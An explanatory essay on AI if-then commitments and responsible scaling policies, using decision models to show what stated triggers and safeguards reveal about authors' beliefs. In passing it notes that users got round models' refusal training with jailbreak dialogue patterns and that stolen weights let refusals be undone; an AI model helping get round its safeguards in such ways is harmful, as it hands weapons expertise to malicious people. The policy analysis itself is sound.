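# If-Then Commitments and the Beliefs Behind AI Safety Recommendations

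## What is an if-then commitment, and what can a safety recommendation hide?

An if-then commitment is a promise about what must happen if an AI system turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Usually, the promise is that specific safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will delay or pause until they are. AI companies began publishing these commitments in 2023, and governments and researchers have since taken up the idea.

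The simpler way to give advice about AI is to make an unconditional recommendation, such as to pause now or not to pause. Such advice is easy to understand and campaign for, but it is a poor guide to what the person giving it thinks will happen.

One recommendation can follow from several different sets of beliefs, so it does not show which set its author holds. This is called underdetermination. One person may say "pause AI now" because she expects very dangerous systems within two years. Another may expect them in twenty, but think that nobody will work out how to align them (make their goals match what people want) without a long head start. A third may not be very worried about either timing or alignment, but believe that governments can reach an agreement today and won't be able to later, once their economies and armies depend on the technology. "Do not pause" is just as ambiguous. It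 may come from someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or from someone who thinks it is large but fears what a rival would do with the lead.

Two people can make the same recommendation while disagreeing about the conditional risk, meaning the chance of serious harm given that a dangerous capability has arrived. Suppose Ana and Ben would each call for a pause if they put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade above 5%. Ana thinks a model capable of causing one is 90% likely to arrive, and that disaster is 10% likely if it does. Ben thinks such a model is 10% likely to arrive, and that disaster is 90% likely if it does. Both put the overall chance at 9% and call for a pause. Yet if such a model appears, Ana will think disaster unlikely and Ben will think it likely. Carla also puts the overall chance at 9%, but she opposes a pause at home because she thinks it would only let an equally dangerous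 foreign project go first, leaving the risk unchanged.

Real people fill these roles. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). At an event in Seoul, LeCun argued against slowing development. He said AI improves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

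Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also opposes a pause, but his reasons are quite different from LeCun's, and a count of who opposes a pause would hide that difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) counts losing control of AI systems and their misuse for bioterrorism among the serious risks, and wants companies to slow down. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks it can be built safely, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

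Lifland (2026) replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. He thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the pause should buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland suspects that he and Amodei disagree because Amodei thinks domestic measures alone could make the risk very small. Amodei never quite says so, and Lifland infers it from how rarely Amodei's essay mentions international coordination. A reader who has only a slogan, without a long essay to examine, has little chance of working out the belief behind it.

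A signature can hide even more about a person's beliefs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. More than 50,000 people signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They got 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of an actual pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Some wanted to get regulators moving. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. The signatories' worries ranged from misinformation and lost jobs to, for a few, human extinction. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line".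 The sample is small and self-selected, so we can't infer what share of all signatories held each view, but it shows that people with very different beliefs signed the same request.

A refusal to sign is no easier to interpret. In October 2025 the same institute asked people to endorse a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely (reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, used the statement to separate people who want to race to superintelligence safely from people who don't want to race at all. Two commenters on his post held back for other reasons, and neither said the danger was small. One expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. The other, who had signed an earlier statement about the risk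 of extinction from AI, liked the safety clause but distrusted settling such a question by popular vote.

People can explain their recommendations, as Amodei and Lifland do at length. The beliefs behind a recommendation are hardest to infer where there is no room for an explanation, as in petitions, polls and headlines. But even an author who gives reasons can pick them to suit an audience, and may leave out the one that would change their mind. An author who states a condition at least names something that would. In December 2026, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were verifiable and included China, which tells readers what he sees as the obstacle.

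### The parts of a commitment

The fullest worked example comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote a primer on it for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an if-then commitment much as Karnofsky does, as a conditional protocol that sets off specific responses when a model reaches a capability threshold fixed in advance. The "if" part is the trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire and companies often call a capability threshold. The "then" part consists of safeguards.

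Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Only a small share of people have this expertise, and few of them would want to use it this way. A model that gave the same help to anyone who asked would greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

Karnofsky's trigger is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, so that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes specify that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field. These figures are policy choices, and raising the 10% to 50% would make the same commitment take effect later, perhaps much later. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but in a follow-up,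 *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion.

If a model has this ability, the developer must put two safeguards in place. The first is to deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice out of it. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but when Karnofsky was writing, users could still get round the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. He suggests that a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, should try to break the protections and certify them only if it fails.

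The second safeguard covers the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model. The developer must store them so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The first safeguard does little without this one, because someone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. This requirement is a problem for companies that publish their weights for anyone to download. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding such a release once a model reaches the trigger, but he does not consider the matter settled, because open models also bring large benefits.

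The ideal test of whether a model has reached the trigger would be to give it to novices and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Developers mostly use much easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is very unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model is one. The tests can also miss a capable model, because it can look incapable until someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools.

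For these reasons a commitment can include a buffer, so that safeguards are required when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present. Under its early policy, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a rough measure of the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer so that a model could not go from safe to dangerous between two tests. Hard decisions have since arisen when models reach the buffer. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

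If a developer cannot provide the two safeguards, Karnofsky's commitment forbids it to deploy or even store a model with the ability. Because training a model involves storing it, the developer would probably have to pause further development once the warning signs appear. The commitment requires little beyond testing from a developer whose model is far from the trigger, which is one reason people who disagree about how soon the danger will come can accept it.

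Many commitments also include an escape clause. Karnofsky suggests that a company might reserve the right to stop complying if a competitor without similar safeguards is close to building more capable models. This addresses a real worry that careful companies might otherwise slow down and leave the field to careless ones. It also makes the promise depend on the company's judgement of its rivals as well as on its own model's abilities.

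### Where the idea came from

Most of this structure already appeared in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely and when it would have to stop. METR said a good policy needed limits, protections, an evaluation procedure, a response (including readiness to pause) and a way for outsiders to check that the company was complying. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. METR also said that a company using the escape clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

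Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the same month as METR's proposal. OpenAI followed in December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024.

Karnofsky did much to explain the phrase "if-then commitments", but his acknowledgements credit it to an earlier paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In that paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major AI companies to set out the specific safety measures they would take if specific red-line capabilities appeared in their systems. They saw these promises as a stopgap until regulation was complete. METR and Karnofsky also doubted that voluntary promises would be enough.

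Governments took up the approach at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies, from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, that agreed to publish safety frameworks and define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. In extreme cases, they agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The number of signatories later grew to twenty, but eight of them had not published a framework by the time *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared.

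METR had hoped that adopting such a policy would be a strong and reliable signal of whether a developer would notice danger and react appropriately. That works only if the trigger and safeguard a company names reveal what it believes about the risk, and firms with quite different beliefs might name the same ones. The company also has to mean what it writes. Huang suspected "ulterior reasons" behind other people's warnings about AI, and a sceptic can ask the same about a promise, which may please regulators, customers or staff whatever the company believes. Anthropic, the first company to publish a policy of this kind, removed its own commitment to pause in February 2026. Did it ever believe in that commitment, and could a reader have told from the text?

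## What can be inferred from a stated condition that an unconditional recommendation does not show?

When an author recommends an action only if a dangerous capability arrives, the recommendation doesn't depend on how likely the author thinks that arrival is. Readers can therefore infer more about what the author expects to happen afterwards. An unconditional recommendation depends on both beliefs, so readers can't separate them from the recommendation alone. A small decision model shows how much readers can learn from a stated condition.

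Let q be the chance that the capability arrives. Let h be the conditional risk, here the chance of a catastrophe if the capability arrives and nobody has put the safeguard in place. The safeguard removes a share r of that risk. A catastrophe would cost L, and the safeguard costs c. Someone who has to decide today, without knowing whether the capability will come, should pay for the safeguard if

q × h × r × L > c.

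Someone who decides once a model has reached the trigger already knows that the capability is here. For that decision q is 1, and the test becomes

h × r × L > c.

Karnofsky applies this second test in words. He wants safeguards to reduce the expected damage from a model by more than they cost, counting the delay or loss of AI's benefits as part of the cost. Few people calculate this explicitly, but anyone who weighs likely damage against cost is roughly doing so.

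### Three authors

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and the safeguard would halve its risk. Three authors accept both figures and disagree only about the probabilities. A is nearly sure the capability will arrive but thinks it would seldom end in catastrophe. B and C both doubt it will arrive. If it did, B thinks a catastrophe would be as likely as not, while C would be only moderately worried.

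| Author | q | h | Value of the safeguard now (q × h × r × L) | Value at the trigger (h × r × L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 250 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 25 |

If the safeguard costs 1, A and B recommend it now and C doesn't. A reader would put A and B on the same side, although they disagree sharply about both probabilities. The if-then commitment does even worse at this price. All three sign it, because 5, 250 and 25 are all more than 1, and a reader who sees only the signatures can't tell the signers apart. Economists call this pooling. (It is also what makes such a commitment attractive to anyone trying to get people with different views to agree.)

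If the cost rises to 10, the commitment starts to distinguish between the three people. A refuses to sign because the safeguard is worth only 5 to her, even when the dangerous model already exists. B and C sign. A and C both recommend against acting now, but A does so because she expects little harm from the capability, and C mainly because she doesn't expect the capability. Their different answers to the commitment reveal this disagreement. B and C give the same answer to the commitment but make different recommendations, since only B would pay 10 today. A reader therefore needs both the recommendations and the answers to the commitment to tell all three apart.

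The same thing happens with Ana and Ben from the previous section, who both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 9%. With the figures used here, once a capable model existed, the safeguard would be worth 50 to Ana and 450 to Ben, so Ben would sign a commitment costing 100, but Ana would not.

Jensen Huang's 0% for an AI doomsday is q multiplied by h, so it is zero if either of them is zero. He might think that no AI will ever be able to cause a doomsday, or that an AI with the ability would never do it. A reader could find out by asking him whether he would accept expensive safeguards for a model that had already shown the ability. He can say yes if he doubts only that such a model will arrive, but he should say no if he thinks that even a capable model would be harmless.

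A stated condition is evidence mainly about the quantities it changes. Amodei's reported condition for supporting a pause, that it be verifiable and include China, changes r and c but not q or h. It is good evidence that he thinks a pause without China would remove too little of the risk or cost too much. It is hardly any evidence about how soon he expects a dangerous model or how dangerous he thinks it would be.

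### Working out q from the answers

At a cost of 1, C said no to action now and yes to the commitment. Together, these answers put an upper limit on q. Her refusal means that q × h × r × L is at most 1, so q is at most 1 divided by h × r × L. If readers know that the safeguard would be worth 25 to her at the trigger, they can conclude that she puts q at 4% or less. (She puts it at 2%.) If they know only that she signed at a cost of 1, the safeguard might be worth barely more than 1 to her, so she could put q at almost anything below 100%.

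Asking about two different prices solves this. Suppose C refuses to pay 1 now but promises to pay 20 if a model reaches the trigger. Then h × r × L must be more than 20, so q must be less than 1/20, or 5%. The reader can work this out without knowing h, r or L. The opposite pair of answers gives a lower limit on q. A would pay 4 now but wouldn't pay 6 at the trigger, so her q must be more than 4/6, or 67%.

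With enough prices, the limits narrow to a single number. The most an author would pay now is q × h × r × L, and the most she would pay at the trigger is h × r × L, so dividing the first by the second gives q. A would pay at most 4.5 now and 5 at the trigger, which gives 90%. B would pay at most 12.5 and 250, which gives 5%, and C would pay at most 0.5 and 25, which gives 2%. A full schedule of answers like this is much more informative than a yes or no to either question, and nobody has to state a probability to provide one.

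Real commitments are harder to draw inferences from. Karnofsky's example about weapons advice doesn't say what the two safeguards would cost, so a reader has to guess before concluding anything from who accepts them. Still, anyone who hears "not now, but yes if the model can do this" can ask how much the speaker would pay for the safeguards now and how much if the model had that capability.

### What the placing of a trigger discloses

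Authors also choose where to put the trigger, and that choice can give away a belief. Medicine has a well-developed version of the idea. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Call the probability of disease p. Treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does a harm H to one who doesn't. The doctor should treat if

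p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which is the same as saying that p must be above H / (B + H). If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is one in five, or 20%.

A reader can also work backwards from a person's threshold for acting to how they weigh the two possible errors. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) consider a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold were 50%, he would be treating the two as equally bad.

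Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first. This gives two thresholds, one where a test becomes worth its risks and a higher one where the doctor should treat without testing. An if-then commitment with a buffer is similar, since the developer tests from early on and adds safeguards when the results get worrying. Someone who sets both thresholds gives readers two choices to interpret.

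The closest match to an if-then commitment is a variant that Djulbegovic and colleagues worked out for patients who have already had a blood clot. The diagnosis is certain, so they set its probability to 1 and it drops out of the sum, just as q does once a model has reached the trigger. The remaining risk, that of another clot, corresponds to h. In the trial they use, the drug rivaroxaban cut that risk from 7.1% to 1.3%, a relative reduction of about 81%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%.

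Not all patients think a bleed is as bad as a clot. Most consider it about three quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%. So two patients can agree on every medical fact and still have thresholds about twenty times apart.

In the AI model, the matching threshold for h is c / (r × L). With the figures above, the commitment is worth signing if h is above 0.2% when the safeguard costs 1, and above 2% when it costs 10. A's 1% is between these two thresholds.

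A doctor's threshold is already a probability, so it shows how she weighs benefit against harm. The trigger in an AI commitment is instead a capability, and the commitment's author has to judge how much harm would follow from that capability. Readers who know the author's values and the burden of the safeguard can infer that judgement from where she set the trigger.

Karnofsky's trigger for weapons advice is a 10% chance that a novice succeeds. In an invented example, a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, someone would make a serious attempt once in ten years, and safeguards would halve the risk. At the trigger, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, and the safeguards prevent half of it. An author who thinks the safeguards cost $500 million a year should therefore set the trigger at 10%. If she set it at 50% while agreeing about the damage, the safeguards and their cost,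 a reader could infer from that number that she expects a serious attempt only once in fifty years.

Karnofsky's own 10% should not be read this way, because he offers his figures as examples, to be adjusted to the risk tolerance and goals of whoever makes the commitment. A cautious company and a bold one could hold identical beliefs and choose different triggers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a procedure that would make it easier to distinguish a company's risk tolerance from its beliefs. The company would first state how much risk it is willing to accept, as regulators do in other industries. (American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours.) It would then estimate which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and put its triggers there. If it published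 both steps, readers could see its tolerance and its beliefs separately.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, AI companies did not appear to have set any such limits on risk. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found that companies mostly expressed acceptable risk through capability thresholds. It also found that many companies measure the risk a model adds to a baseline, but use different baselines. The same trigger can therefore reflect different beliefs, depending on the company's baseline.

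### When beliefs and values cannot be told apart

All of these inferences rely on an assumption about values, and decision theorists have shown that observing more choices does not remove the need for one. The product h × r × L shows part of the problem. An author who thinks a catastrophe is 50% likely and would cause a loss of 1,000 behaves just like one who thinks it is 5% likely and would cause a loss of 10,000. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) makes the general point that if both beliefs and utility are subjective, a high value may come from either.

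In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a person chooses as if she gave every possible state of the world a probability and every outcome a utility, and then picked the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose she prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if it is sunny. We can infer that she thinks rain more likely only if $100 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun.

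Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a man whose bets misrepresent his beliefs. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but any money he won would be worth half as much to him if she died. He therefore bets like a man who gives her a two-in-three chance of survival and would value the money equally either way. His choices break none of Savage's rules, yet anyone who used Savage's method to infer his beliefs from them would get his opinion wrong. If her death would leave him too devastated to care about money, he would stake nothing on it and would look certain that she will live.

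Baccelli also imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win but dreads it so much that no payoff would console her. Anyone who took her bets as forecasts would be badly misled. A person who expects an AI catastrophe is in much the same position when offered a bet on it.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives a general proof, only a few lines long, that even someone who saw every choice a person could ever make could not tell which beliefs were hers. Suppose we replace her probabilities with any others that give every state some chance of happening. If we then multiply the utility in each state by the old probability and divide it by the new one, each probability times its utility stays the same, so she makes exactly the same choices.

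The economist Jacques Drèze raised the problem as early as 1961. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, later developed a version of Savage's theory in which utility can depend on the event and the probabilities are no longer unique. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage himself called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

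A schedule of the longest delays B would accept can mislead a reader in the same way. Suppose each month of delay would hurt B ten times as much if the capability had arrived, because his rivals would be close to it too. At the trigger he would then accept a delay of at most 25 months instead of 250. If he acts today, he bears the delay whether or not the capability arrives, so a month has an average weight of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.45. The longest delay he would accept today is 12.5 / 1.45, or about 8.6 months. A reader who divides 8.6 by 25 will conclude that B puts q at 34%, when he actually puts it at 5%.

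One remedy is to ask hypothetical questions. Karni, Schmeidler and others have studied what people would choose if they were told the probabilities. If B imagined that the chance of the capability arriving was one half, he would accept about 22.7 months of delay today. He would accept only 12.5, half of his 25, if a month of delay were equally bad whether or not the capability arrived. A reader can use the difference between 22.7 and 12.5 to work out the factor of ten and correct the 34% back to 5%. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in some such way. The drawback is that B never has to act on his answer, so he has no need to answer truthfully.

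Tsakas tries to use only ordinary bets by adding a second uncertain event, which he calls a proxy. In his example, a woman's paralysed husband may recover, and he joins a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the real drug. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he got the drug or the placebo, so her bets on that question are reliable evidence of what she believes. Suppose they show that she puts the chance he got the drug at 80% if he recovered and 40% if he didn't. These have to average out to the known 50%, which happens only if she puts his chance of recovery at 25%. It follows that she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo. The method still assumes that she doesn't care which treatment he got, but that is much easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care whether he recovers.

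Taken strictly, this problem means that someone reading an AI policy can infer very little about the beliefs behind it. Baccelli concludes that if a person's choices depend on what happens in some event, we can safely infer only that she doesn't consider the event impossible. By that standard, B's willingness to pay 250 shows only that his h isn't zero.

That seems too strict for practical purposes, because people's values usually differ within limits. The safeguard is worth fifty times as much to B at the trigger as it is to A. If values alone explained this, B would have to consider the same catastrophe fifty times as bad as A does. If both regard millions of deaths as a disaster, a difference in beliefs is the more likely explanation. A twofold difference would not support any conclusion about beliefs.

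### When the safeguard takes longer to build than the warning allows

The example so far assumes that the safeguard is in place as soon as an AI model reaches the trigger. If that were realistic, nobody would have a reason to act early. B could pay 1 today, or promise to pay 1 if the capability arrives, which has a 5% chance of happening. Both options give him the same protection, but the promise costs him only 0.05 on average. Someone who insists on acting now must therefore believe something the example leaves out, often that the safeguard will take too long to build if work starts only at the trigger.

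Karnofsky thinks developers should adopt a quick, cheap measure as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, with no need for a commitment. He reserves commitments for measures that are very costly or need long preparation, such as the two safeguards in his weapons example. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), Karnofsky adds that many risks from AI have not emerged yet but could emerge quickly. The assumption that removed q from the sum is therefore weakest for the safeguards these commitments cover.

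Suppose the safeguard takes twelve months to build, the tests give six months' warning, and each month of delay costs 5. Under the commitment, the developer has to wait for the remaining six months, which raises the cost of the safeguard by 30, to 31. B still signs, since the safeguard is worth 250 to him, but A and C now refuse. A would still recommend building the safeguard today, since that costs only 1.

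A supports action today but rejects the promise to act later. In the simple model, these answers would be inconsistent if the safeguard were equally burdensome now and later, because it can't be worth more before the capability arrives than after. A real person who gives both answers may expect too little warning to act in time, so her refusal to sign shouldn't be taken to mean that she thinks the capability is harmless.

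B would be willing either to build today or to sign and wait, and his choice again depends on the chance q. Building today costs him 1. Waiting costs him 31 with a probability of 5%, or 1.55 on average, so he builds today. If he put q below about 3.2%, he would wait. His signature is the same in both cases, and only the date he starts work depends on how likely he thinks the capability is.

A developer can avoid the delay by setting the trigger at a warning sign that appears twelve months before the dangerous ability. But some models that set off the warning will never gain that ability, so the author has to multiply h by the chance that the model does. If that chance is one in ten, the safeguard is worth 0.5 to A at the warning, 25 to B and 2.5 to C. At a cost of 1, A refuses and C signs. Support for an early trigger therefore depends on a forecast of AI progress as well as on the harm the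 author expects, though the forecast covers only the months after the warning.

This makes a developer's preparations worth watching alongside its promise. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes how a company could plan for a commitment by predicting when models will reach the trigger and staffing its teams to have the safeguards ready by then. He quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of dangerous capability. A company that made the same promise but expected to need the safeguards only in ten years could have put off much of that hiring.

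## Why can people who disagree about AI risk sign the same commitment?

People who disagree about AI risk can sign the same if-then commitment because they don't have to agree on when the danger will arrive, or whether it ever will. Advocates count this among the main strengths of if-then commitments. It also means that readers can learn little about the signers' timelines from the commitment.

In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky calls his example about weapons advice a possible compromise between people who think the capability could emerge imminently and people who think it will take a very long time, if it comes at all. The first group can expect important safeguards soon, and the second can expect to do little beyond testing. The two groups therefore expect the same commitment to cost different amounts. If the safeguards would cost $1 billion, someone who is sure the capability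 is near expects to spend about that much, while someone who puts the chance at 1% expects to spend $10 million on average.

METR had made a similar pitch a year earlier. It hoped to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry and want to find out what the threats are by building more advanced systems. Developers would stop if tests found dangerous capabilities and carry on if the worries turned out to be overblown. Some readers feared that people would take the proposal as a substitute for an immediate global pause, so METR revised it and added a note that its staff held differing views on pauses.

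People at either end of the debate may still refuse to sign an if-then commitment. Critics pointed out in 2023 that the compromise mainly accommodates people who are less worried than its advocates, since it offers no immediate pause to those who think AI development is already too dangerous. Karnofsky concedes that the approach probably won't be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

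Paul Christiano, whose ideas METR's proposal drew on, was relatively worried about AI risk. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. But he thought a global pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he feared that a pause in the West alone would drive development into jurisdictions with looser rules. He judged the risk at the time low enough for a developer to continue if it had a good plan for noticing and reacting to rising risk. He argued that scaling policies could deliver most of the benefit of a pause and were "desirable according to a broader set of perspectives and beliefs".

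Christiano guessed that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He still thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction are not being "responsible". He added that a more pessimistic person might see a risk of global catastrophe above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy. Such a person presumably sees a greater initial danger and also expects the policies to work less well, since a tenfold cut would leave a risk of at most 10% even if catastrophe were otherwise certain.

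The two of them could endorse the same policy, and nobody could tell from its text how their beliefs differ. Readers know what Christiano believed because he wrote a separate post about it. Companies could do the same. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends that companies sometimes explain their plans for various situations and keep these explanations separate from binding commitments.

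### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Courts have long relied on this kind of agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls it an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they believe we have duties to nature, because they want to keep ecosystems stable, or because they hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine.

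Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime prevention. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Someone who read only the guidelines couldn't tell which theory of punishment any commissioner held.

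Sunstein thinks such agreements do a lot of good. Judges have little time and have to go on working together, and a judge who avoids grand theory lets the losing side keep its deepest convictions. Similarly, someone who thinks the danger is remote can sign an if-then commitment without conceding the argument. But Sunstein warns that agreement doesn't make a rule good. A ban on work by people under twenty would be unjust and inefficient even if everyone agreed on what it meant.

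People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. American legislators have told agencies to make regulation "feasible" or to leave "a margin of safety", and let others work out what those phrases mean. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, points out that such agreements can hide large-scale disagreement about particular cases. The commitments sixteen companies made in Seoul are partly of this kind. Each company could define its thresholds for intolerable risk using capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place or other factors, so two companies could sign with very different ideas of what is intolerable.

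Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers focused on present harms and those focused on more advanced AI to work together on shared goals, such as regulating military uses, without first settling their differences. They also warned that these agreements can be brittle, because people who skip the underlying argument may not know where their practical agreement ends, and a later question may suddenly break it. People who stop arguing early might also miss a better policy.

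An if-then commitment is most likely to break down when a model gets close to the trigger. The safeguard may cost more than expected, and signers who see little conditional risk will then want to leave, as A did in the decision model when the cost rose from 1 to 10. Or the signers may disagree about whether the model has reached the trigger.

### How sure must a test be, and what if it misses something?

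METR claimed that its policies would suit both people who are worried about AI risk and people who aren't, but added in brackets, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" When tests are imperfect, the two groups disagree about timing again.

Suppose a test catches 90% of the models that have a dangerous ability and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't. Dana expects the ability soon and thinks there is a 50% chance that the newest model has it. Eli thinks the ability is decades away and puts the chance at 2%. Here is what each should believe after seeing the result.

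| Chance that the model has the ability | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 2% |
| If the test flags it | 82% | 8% |
| If the test clears it | 11% | 0.25% |

Dana and Eli both promised to act if a model had the ability. When the test flags this one, Dana thinks it is time to act and Eli thinks it is probably a false alarm. When the test clears it, Dana may still want safeguards, because an 11% chance that the model can advise on weapons is high, and Eli will think she is trying to change the agreement.

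They could avoid the argument by promising to act whenever the test flags a model, even if they doubt the result. Eli would then be agreeing to act on flags that he expects to be false alarms more than nine times out of ten. METR also didn't want tests that constantly raise false alarms, and it wasn't sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without raising so many. A commitment that doesn't specify how reliable the tests must be leaves these problems for later.

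A test can also miss the danger completely. Critics objected in 2023 that a commitment described as conditional on risk is really conditional on the risks somebody notices. They argued that tests can show that a model is dangerous but, in the current state of knowledge, can't show that it is safe. A model might behave well in every situation the testers thought of but badly in one they missed. Nobody would have broken the commitment in that case, because as far as anyone knew the model had never reached the trigger.

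Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, and that the most important risk may be one nobody has thought of yet. But he argues that different dangers often call for the same safeguards. For example, a company that secures its model weights because of biological weapons also protects them against thieves with other plans. Christiano instead thinks that strong signs of dangerous capabilities will probably appear before anything catastrophic happens.

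These answers make the commitments look more useful, but they don't remove the objection. If tests would miss half of all dangerous models, a promise that depends on those tests can prevent at most half of the harm, however good the safeguards are. A reader also learns little from a signature about the signer's view of the tests, since one person may sign because she trusts them and another may think they are poor but sign because nothing better is available. To tell them apart, a reader would have to ask what each wants done about dangers that the tests don't find.

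### Stating the risk instead of the capability

A commitment can also leave out how much risk its author is willing to accept. Any company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone uses the model's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. A capability threshold does not include that figure.

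A risk threshold would state how much risk is acceptable. A company might say that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. British nuclear regulation already works this way. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

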